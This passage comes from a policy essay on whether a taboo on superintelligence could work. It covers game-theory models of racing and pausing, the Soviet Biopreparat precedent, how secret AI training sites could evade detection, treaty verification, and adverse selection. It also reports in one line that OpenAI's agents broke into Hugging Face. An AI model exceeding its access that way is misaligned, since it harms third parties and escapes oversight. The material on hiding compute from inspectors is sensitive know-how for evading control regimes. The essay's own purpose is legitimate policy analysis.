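- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a head start or extra speed decides the race.

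The 15% risk from racing is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. A state's expected payoff is

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where p is its chance of winning and r is its rival's level of safety. The first half covers winning, with or without control, and the second covers losing to a rival that may or may not keep control. If W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so C measures how much worse disaster is than total defeat.

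From this formula the authors derive two thresholds. A state does better to pause beside a pausing rival if

C > [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C > [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The table gives the results for states that are level and for a leader and follower separated by a gap of 0.1. Unless the table says otherwise, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

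| State | Pauses beside a pausing rival if C is above | Pauses against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader | 0.39 | 4.31 |
| Follower | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| Either of two equal states, W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Either of two equal states, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

The two thresholds for equal states are far apart because a state that pauses alone does little to reduce the risk of disaster. If the rival is racing, pausing lowers that risk only from 15% to 12%, and cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. If the rival is pausing, racing increases the state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but also increases the risk of disaster from zero to 12%.

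Four outcomes are possible. When C is low, both states race (preemption). When it is very high, both pause (safe harmony). In between, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, and which happens depends on trust. The fourth outcome, subversion, requires a larger gap between the leader and the follower. If the leader's head start is 0.2 and C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, since it will still win 62% of the time, while the follower races because it has no other real chance of winning.

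The payoff formula also shows how much trust a pause requires. If C is 2, each of two equal states should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause. The threshold falls to 48% if C is 3 and to 20% if C is 5. Governments that are more afraid of losing control therefore need much less confidence in each other to pause.

### A pause that somebody still wins

Roussel and colleagues use "moratorium" to mean a slower race. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and collects the prize. Because a mutual slowdown preserves the leading state's advantage, that state finds it easier to pause than the follower does, whereas in Grieco's formula the leader was the reluctant one. A ban on building superintelligence would remove that advantage.

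A lasting taboo is harder to justify within the same model. Suppose one of two equal states gives up superintelligence for good while the other races. The state that gives it up can no longer win, and it still faces a 15% risk of disaster, because one racer is enough to cause it. If W is 1, no value of C makes giving up alone the better choice. If both states give it up, and each values that peace at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, a state that cheated would have no competitor. Each therefore keeps its word only if C is above 2.33, compared with 1.59 in the original version. The paper therefore supports careful development better than it supports never building superintelligence.

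Like Aguirre, his co-author Risto Uuk is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and other members of the institute commented on drafts. Anyone can check the paper's algebra, so the connection matters more for its choice of assumptions and its claim that governments increasingly fear losing control. Much of the evidence for that claim dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

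### Dilemma or distrust

Realists often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a nuclear example. A country loses 1 by building weapons, but if it alone builds them, it can take 2 from its rival. Building earns a country 1 instead of 0 if its rival stays unarmed, and limits its loss to 1 instead of 2 if the rival arms, so both countries build and each loses 1.

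Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when this description fits AI. The authors, who work at RAND, consider two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates at the expense of safety, both pay a cost c. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of still finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

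(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. When c is below 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is above 24, the game becomes a coordination game in which mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because once one country accelerates, both face the full harm and the other can't reduce it by holding back.

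Abraham and colleagues also model a game of many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. Suppose c is 10 in the same example, so the net temptation to accelerate is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and each country sticks to its strategy, caution has to earn about 1.6 more per round than acceleration to offset that temptation. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer, as Downs and colleagues' argument about deep agreements would suggest.

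*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that no informed state should see superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from the assumption behind most calls to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The system would also be powerful enough to defeat its makers if they lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, so an American project might end the democracy it was meant to defend.

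They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects its rival to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those figures, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. That conclusion depends heavily on the figures, which they chose to illustrate the game's structure. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states need far more confidence in their rival's restraint unless C is high.

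Katzke and Futerman also think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They accept that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could change this. Their own argument gives a government good reason to suspect cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence.

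*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. This suggests that even players who prefer mutual restraint can end up racing. But players who took risks endangered only themselves, so the experiment does not show what people would do if one reckless player could ruin both.

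The two-state models also leave out other competitors. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few could compete with the United States or China today, but cheaper methods could bring some back into the race, and Armstrong and colleagues found that extra competitors usually increase the danger.

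### How large is the prize?

All these models depend on how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. AI may improve through many steps, each too small to let the leader defeat a rival one step behind. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and a clever system would still need factories to make them.

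They add that a big lead is hard to keep. Each further improvement may take more computing power than the last, which would help followers catch up. A follower can also train its own model on the leader's answers, or steal the leader's model. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop the best-equipped states. A rival that saw itself falling badly behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

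Critics have pointed out that China is probably only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that once AI systems can do all the research needed to build their successors, a lead of months could become overwhelming before a rival caught up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion of progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control, in which case no country would have the advantage. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point. Gradual progress would give rivals time to copy the leader or intervene, so only a sudden leap could produce a decisive advantage, and a sudden leap would give engineers the least time to work out how to control the result. This is a strong argument, because a government that expects a decisive victory must also expect control to be hardest. But control might still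 be possible, so a government confident in its engineers could accept the argument and still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own figures don't settle whether a state should race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They then cut mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, because a state whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a state unsure of its rival would never do worse by racing and might do better.

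They therefore need another argument, which is that a country can influence whether its rival races, because racing persuades the rival that there is a race to win. In 2025 they could plausibly add that governments had not yet begun to race, but that was before President Trump's speech to the UN. The view is also less independent of Roussel and colleagues' model than it looks, because Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers.

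### Threatening to break the machine

Between the world wars, armies ready to retaliate in kind protected the rule against using gas, but a ban on building superintelligence has no such protection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, as a substitute. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM works by pre-emption instead of retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

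*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Ideally none of this would be necessary, because governments that expected sabotage would restrain their own companies. The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest is AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, which is close to what Aguirre and Casar now want to ban. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and they think the threat of sabotage could push governments towards inspections.

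Critics question whether the threat would work. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would struggle to observe each other's progress. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that bombing a data centre does not destroy a better algorithm, so sabotage can delay a project but probably not stop it permanently. If companies secured their systems against hackers, countries could sabotage them only with missiles, and a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war.

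Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race towards superintelligence would create most of these dangers anyway, and that clear warnings would at least make them more predictable. They also argue that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the two sides would recognise the same danger at the same time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models US–China rivalry as a game. When the game is played once, both countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

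Sabotage also needs a norm to support it. Other critics called the threats "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence and say the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect norms to adapt once governments understand the danger. This resembles Mearsheimer's view that norms follow the balance of power. But a taboo already in place would make it easier for a government to justify sabotage to its allies and its own public. The taboo might therefore make a threat more credible, but it could also make a war easier to start.

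### What a taboo could change

A taboo could change how leaders judge the cost of losing control. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this matters most if leaders in both states change their judgment. Suppose one of two equal states puts this cost, C, at 10 and the other puts it at 1. The more worried state pauses, while the other races and wins 82% of the time, but the risk of disaster only falls from 15% to 12%. A campaign that persuaded only Washington or only Beijing would therefore make the other likely to win while removing little of the danger.

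Persuading leaders that disaster is more likely makes them want an agreement more, but they would still need to be monitored to make sure they kept it. If the risk from racing is 50% instead of 15%, two equal states will pause together even when disaster is no worse than defeat, but neither will pause alone unless C is above about 73. In this model, taking greater risks also makes a racer much faster, so a state that paused alone would almost certainly lose and would hardly reduce the danger.

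A taboo could help most by building trust. Katzke and Futerman think that public promises are too weak to change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake, because breaking them brings only embarrassment. But in a trust dilemma, a promise can help without changing incentives if it convinces the rival that the state already prefers restraint. A speech is poor evidence of that preference. Laws that bind the state's own projects, engineers who refuse the work, and officials willing to report violations would be better evidence if the rival could see them.

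Stigma could also reduce the value of winning, W, for example if other countries refused to trade with the winner. With two equal states, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the threshold for pausing together, from 1.59 to 0.81. Like any later punishment, refusing to trade would fail against a truly decisive advantage. Sharing the benefits of a safe system or making the loser harder to dominate would reduce W more directly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something similar for the United States, which would build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled forces without trying to win the race or slow it down.

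To represent a taboo in the strict sense, game theorists would have to remove the option to race. If one state had given up that option and its rival knew this, the rival would no longer have to race out of fear. It could still race out of ambition, and in the version where both states give up superintelligence for good, it would race whenever C was below 2.33.

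## Whether stigma would push development into secret state programs

A government could promise never to build superintelligence and then build it in secret. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons, and the scale of its programme makes it the most worrying precedent for a taboo on building superintelligence.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban making and owning a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union signed it that April. In 1973, before the treaty took effect, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines, antibiotics and other civilian products. Its real purpose was to apply modern biology to germ warfare. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, had persuaded the country's leaders that Soviet molecular biology was falling behind and that a weapons programme would pay for it to catch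 up.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that the Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s, roughly half of them in his organisation. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. A plant that Alibek once ran at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a year of war.

Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind the production of real medicines, and many of its junior staff believed they were helping to defend the country against disease. American analysts had identified suspicious plants in satellite images by the mid-1970s, but a tank for growing anthrax looks much like a tank for growing vaccine. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found their explanation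 plausible. He led the research that disproved it, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Defectors exposed the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four institutes, where their hosts denied everything. Alibek joined the return visit to the United States that December. He had believed the Americans were cheating too, but he found their old weapons plants abandoned, and he emigrated to America the following year. Early in 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme to President Bush, and in April he banned it by decree. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

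### What the treaty changed

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons in secret since the 1920s. No treaty forbade the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons, but it was just as secretive about them and designed them in closed cities that did not appear on maps. The germ programme would almost certainly have been secret even without a treaty or stigma.

The treaty probably explains the civilian front, since a government that had renounced germ weapons needed an innocent reason for building fermentation plants. It doesn't explain the expansion nearly as well. Ovchinnikov warned about falling behind in science, and Soviet officials also suspected the Americans of cheating. The treaty couldn't settle that suspicion because it had no inspectors. It also let countries keep germs for protective purposes, and complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

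Biopreparat is therefore strong evidence that a determined government can ignore a ban nobody can check, but weaker evidence that stigma causes secret programmes. The accident at Sverdlovsk comes closest to the harm that critics fear. Explaining it honestly would have meant admitting a treaty breach, so officials lied, and local doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had made them ill. But the plant was older than the treaty, and the Soviet government also hid nuclear accidents that broke no treaty.

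Other governments stopped. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty. The public was angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and about a nerve agent test in Utah that had apparently killed thousands of sheep. Nixon's advisers also told him that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for germ weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Sweden seriously considered building a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, until opposition grew, including within the governing party. The government then limited its scientists to research on protection against nuclear attack, though some work on bomb design continued under that label. It gave up the option of building a bomb when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

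In both countries, people could argue about the weapon in public, and the government had decided it didn't need the weapon. South Africa ratified the germ weapons treaty in 1975, but its government felt besieged in the 1980s and ran a secret programme through front companies. Condemnation seems to end programmes that a government only half wants, but to have much less effect on those it thinks it needs. This record may also make stigma look more effective than it is, because it leaves out any programme that stayed hidden.

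### What a training project gives away

A large AI training project is harder to disguise than a germ weapons plant, which can pass for a vaccine factory. The AI project needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, electricity, cooling equipment and people who know how to use the chips. Researchers measure such projects in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

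The table's estimates of what outsiders could see at each size come from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), *How to Catch a GPU*. The training times show how long a site would take to perform 10^26 operations, the single calculations that add up to a training run. They are based on figures in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which assumes that chips run at half their top speed.

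| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | At least 100 megawatts | 12 days | A site that uses as much electricity as a small city |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | About 4 months | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | About 3 years | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | About 32 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

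Detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on a building this small would still stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite software that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that.

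Those results are for owners who were not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state trying to hide might conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents or, with difficulty, 100,000. It could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some aircraft carriers have reactors large enough for 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could also train a large model on the seabed, but that satellites would probably notice the ships needed to build and maintain the site. Disguising the data centre as an ordinary factory would be easier, because lorries and workers would not look unusual there.

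Investigators can also trace many chips before they reach a building. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

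Outsiders may detect a secret project through its people sooner than through its buildings. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so a rival's spies could notice if a few hundred of them stopped publishing. In 2016 the physicist David Grimes used three exposed conspiracies to estimate how often insiders reveal a secret. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a programme of 60,000 people would have one leak about every four years, while an AI project of 2,000 people lasting three years would have only about a 2% chance of any leak. Three cases are little evidence for such a figure. People who thought the work monstrous would be more likely to talk, although Pasechnik, who was appalled by his own work, took about fifteen years to leave.

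### Smaller runs

These methods all work better the more computing power a dangerous system needs, and in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that leading models need less than outsiders had thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many of them took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure.

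According to the table, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of that size in about four months. That is roughly the smallest site that satellites can be expected to find, and a determined state might hide it. Some proposed limits now look far too high. Koopmanschap and Barten list two treaty proposals, by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, that would ban training runs only above 10^27 operations but require licences from 10^25. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 to define frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants large developers' obligations to begin at 10^25 instead.

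In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the LessWrong forum called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and that the important figure is how much a dangerous system would need. Nobody knows that figure. The final training run is also only part of the work. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use enormous amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. A secret project with 10,000 chips could repeat what others had worked out, but would struggle to get ahead of them.

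The larger problem is that the required computing power keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut it by two-thirds every year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. It could then run with chillers no bigger than a hospital's, and a ban based only on the number of chips would soon fail to catch it.

### The draft agreement

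The most detailed plan for verifying a ban on superintelligence is a November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of the figure Kaplan gave, and require approval for those above 10^22. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a declared site. They would update a register of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

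Inspectors would watch the chips in person and through cameras. They could measure power use and data traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to check that it matched the owner's description. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Spies, satellites, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers would help find anything a government had left off the register.

Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes many of the same checks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it includes inspections of chip factories and cryptographic proofs that would let a company show, without revealing its model, that it trained the one it declared. Such proofs could ease the conflict Coe and Vaynman described between checking a rival and protecting one's own secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that the eight proposals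 they compare focus much more on monitoring declared sites than on finding hidden ones, although a ban is most likely to fail at finding hidden ones.

The draft calls it a significant challenge to become confident that a government is not running a secret project with undeclared chips. According to the draft, 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to find and 10,000 probably would be too, but it is unclear whether 1,000 would be. The draft also proposes banning research into better algorithms, because they could let a secret project use fewer chips and so be harder to detect. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called the difficulty of verifying that research ban one of the plan's weak points.

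The draft has another weakness similar to one in the 1972 treaty. Its governing council would have to approve surprise inspections of suspected sites. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would generally act only by consensus, so the country under suspicion might be able to block an inspection. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and could treat a refusal as a warning.

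Estimates of how much a state could hide are rare. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about another proposed US–China agreement, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count is about 300,000, or thirty times as many as the four-month run would need. A state could not count on controlling all of these, since smugglers, companies and rival governments would hold some of them. A comment on *additional research for plan a* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project in that scenario, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. Neither figure is an estimate of the odds of catching the project.

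### Secrecy without a taboo

AI development is already secretive, so stigma can be blamed only for any secrecy it adds. Companies usually hide how much computing power they use for competitive reasons, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged when he discussed the 10^26 figure. They also keep their best models to themselves for months. Anthropic scores its models on an index that combines many capability tests. According to 机器之心, its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while an unreleased model from September 2026 scored 181.8 and another from November scored 186.3.

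AI companies may never release their most powerful models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that both companies held models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Their concern was the danger of releasing the models, not stigma. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is right, because a model that employees use to write code and run experiments can do damage even if no customer has access to it.

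Public pressure has recently made companies more open. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on the company's progress in November as part of a proposal for slowing down, and Kaplan published Anthropic's data in reply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see inside AI companies, and promises to give independent evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. The companies can be this open because building powerful AI is still respectable. Under a taboo, Kaplan's graph of three unreleased models would be close to an admission of wrongdoing, and he might not have published it.

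Governments reveal less than companies do. In 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American agencies that handle classified information, and the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for uses that include nuclear weapons research. In these cases the government was using a company's model. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large, secret, state-run data centres probably did not exist, but that governments might build them as they came to see AI as strategically important. Military value alone would be reason enough to build them. President Trump has since put the director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which suggests that more of the work will be classified.

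The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret before there was a nuclear taboo. The American government hid the work from its enemies, and would have done so whatever the public thought. A taboo on superintelligence would therefore add little secrecy to a military programme. It would make companies more secretive, since they now boast about their aims to attract investors and staff. But a company has trouble hiding a project worth tens of billions of dollars from the people who pay for it. If stigma made commercial work impossible, the most likely secret project would be one that a government took over.

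### The price of hiding

A government that took over development would lose time. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet germ programme in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that secrecy slowed it by preventing scientists in different institutes from learning from one another. The Manhattan Project was secret and fast, but its scientists mostly believed in the work and it could recruit almost anyone it wanted. A stigmatised project would also be secret, but it would lack willing recruits. American AI researchers can resign, which Soviet biologists could not easily do, so a state that can order its scientists to work would lose less time.

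A government could partly make up for this by taking what companies had already built. If it seized a finished model and its developers' notes, it would start near the frontier even with a much smaller staff. It would have more to seize if the taboo came after companies had trained very capable models.

The loss of scrutiny is harder to measure. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only because Hugging Face was free to talk about it. Accidents at a secret project might look like foreign attacks or never become public. Its engineers could not ask outside experts whether a safety test was any good, and its managers could dismiss a worried employee without anyone outside hearing of it. Inspectors with security clearances could replace some of this scrutiny if the government gave them the power to stop the work. The Soviet Union appointed no such inspectors, and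 the residents of Sverdlovsk learned the truth about the anthrax leak there thirteen years later.

Whether pushing a project into secrecy reduces the overall risk depends on how much secrecy slows the project compared with how much more dangerous it makes it. Suppose an open project has a 60% chance of building superintelligence and, if it succeeds, a 15% chance of losing control. The overall risk is 9%. If secrecy doubled the chance of losing control to 30%, the risk would fall only if the hidden project had less than a 30% chance of succeeding. Lost staff and scarce chips could plausibly lower its chances that much while training requires large sites, but this is less likely once a thousand chips are enough.

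If a project would have been secret anyway, stigma removes little outside scrutiny, and it may still deter recruits or encourage someone to reveal the project. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a taboo that closes down companies which now publish their test results and admit outside evaluators, but leaves an interested government free to hire their staff. ControlAI's draft binds the Crown, so a British court could punish the state's own engineers under it, but only if somebody told the police about the project.

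## Who carries on when careful developers stop

A taboo could make AI development more dangerous even if nobody hid anything. If shame drove out the companies that worry most about safety, companies that worry less might gain their customers, chips and engineers. A simple calculation shows when the harm from this adverse selection would outweigh the taboo's benefits.

### The break-even point

Suppose careful developers do eight units of AI work, each with a hazard of 1, and reckless developers do two units, each with a hazard of 5. The total risk is 8 + 10, or 18. If the careful developers stop and nobody replaces them, the total falls to 10. If the reckless developers take up half of the abandoned work, they add four units at 5 each, and the total rises to 30.

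Displacement, d, is the share of abandoned work that other developers take up. If careful work has a hazard of c per unit and reckless work a hazard of r, each careful unit that stops removes c from the total and adds d × r. Stopping therefore raises the total risk when

d > c / r

In the example, c/r is one-fifth, so stopping backfires once displacement exceeds 20%. The same test applies whether one careful company stops or all of them do. The table repeats the example with less reckless rivals.

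| Hazard of reckless work | Break-even displacement | Risk before stopping | Risk if rivals take up nothing | Half | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 18 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 12 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 10.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

If care made no difference, c would equal r, and stopping could raise the risk only if rivals took up more work than the careful developers had dropped. Many supporters of a taboo think care makes almost no difference with superintelligence, because no developer knows how to control it. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how plausible it is that a careful company could build superintelligence much more safely than a reckless one.

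Displacement would also depend on how the stigma stopped careful developers. Customers can switch to another company's model in an afternoon, and a rival can rent idle chips, but an engineer who quits because the work seems wrong is unlikely to do it for someone more reckless. A stigma that persuaded engineers the work was wrong would therefore displace less than one that bankrupted their employer and left them looking for jobs.

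The model leaves out several other effects. Careful developers publish safety methods that rivals copy, so if they stopped, reckless work could become more dangerous. But rivals also copy their technical advances, and would progress more slowly without them. Slower progress would give everyone more time to work on safety, and race models suggest that having fewer competitors would reduce the pressure to cut corners. A taboo might also restrain reckless developers directly. If suppliers refused to serve them, and this halved their original work in the first example, the break-even point would rise from 20% to 32.5%.

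### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer who carries on after the others stop need not be careless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. All of them want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead. When any member of a group can act for all, the most optimistic member decides, and has probably made a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out the same problem in auctions, where the winner valued the item more than anyone else did and so may have paid too much.

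In the model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With four independent agents, the chance that at least one will make this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%.

A campaign for a taboo achieves little if it mostly persuades people who already had doubts. If eight of ten developers would have held back anyway, persuading them changes nothing, because the two optimists still decide whether superintelligence gets built. The campaign has to reach the most confident developer, who is probably the least willing to listen.

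Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the right threshold rises from 0 for a single agent to 1 for four. Or they could defer to a group decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and they did so until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. A taboo would be a much blunter way to make developers defer. National laws such as the American and British bills would not be enough, because they would leave the decision with the government most optimistic about the technology, which would be the most likely to allow it.

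The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If lifting a taboo required everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party could keep it in place indefinitely, even if the taboo was a mistake. Bostrom later came to fear a similar outcome, a permanent ban.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* challenges the idea by citing its inventors' own concession that history may not support them, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that agents who understand the problem can allow for it and avoid much of the harm. These are good reasons not to silence dissenters in general, but weaker reasons to let one optimist build a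 system that nobody could switch off. The world could learn from a bad leak, but it might not survive a superintelligence that went wrong.

### Tobacco shares and cement works

Stigmatised industries offer some evidence about who steps in when others withdraw. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions held about 23% of the shares in these companies, against 28% for comparable ones. Pension funds, universities and other investors open to public criticism avoided these shares, but mutual funds and independent investment advisers did not.

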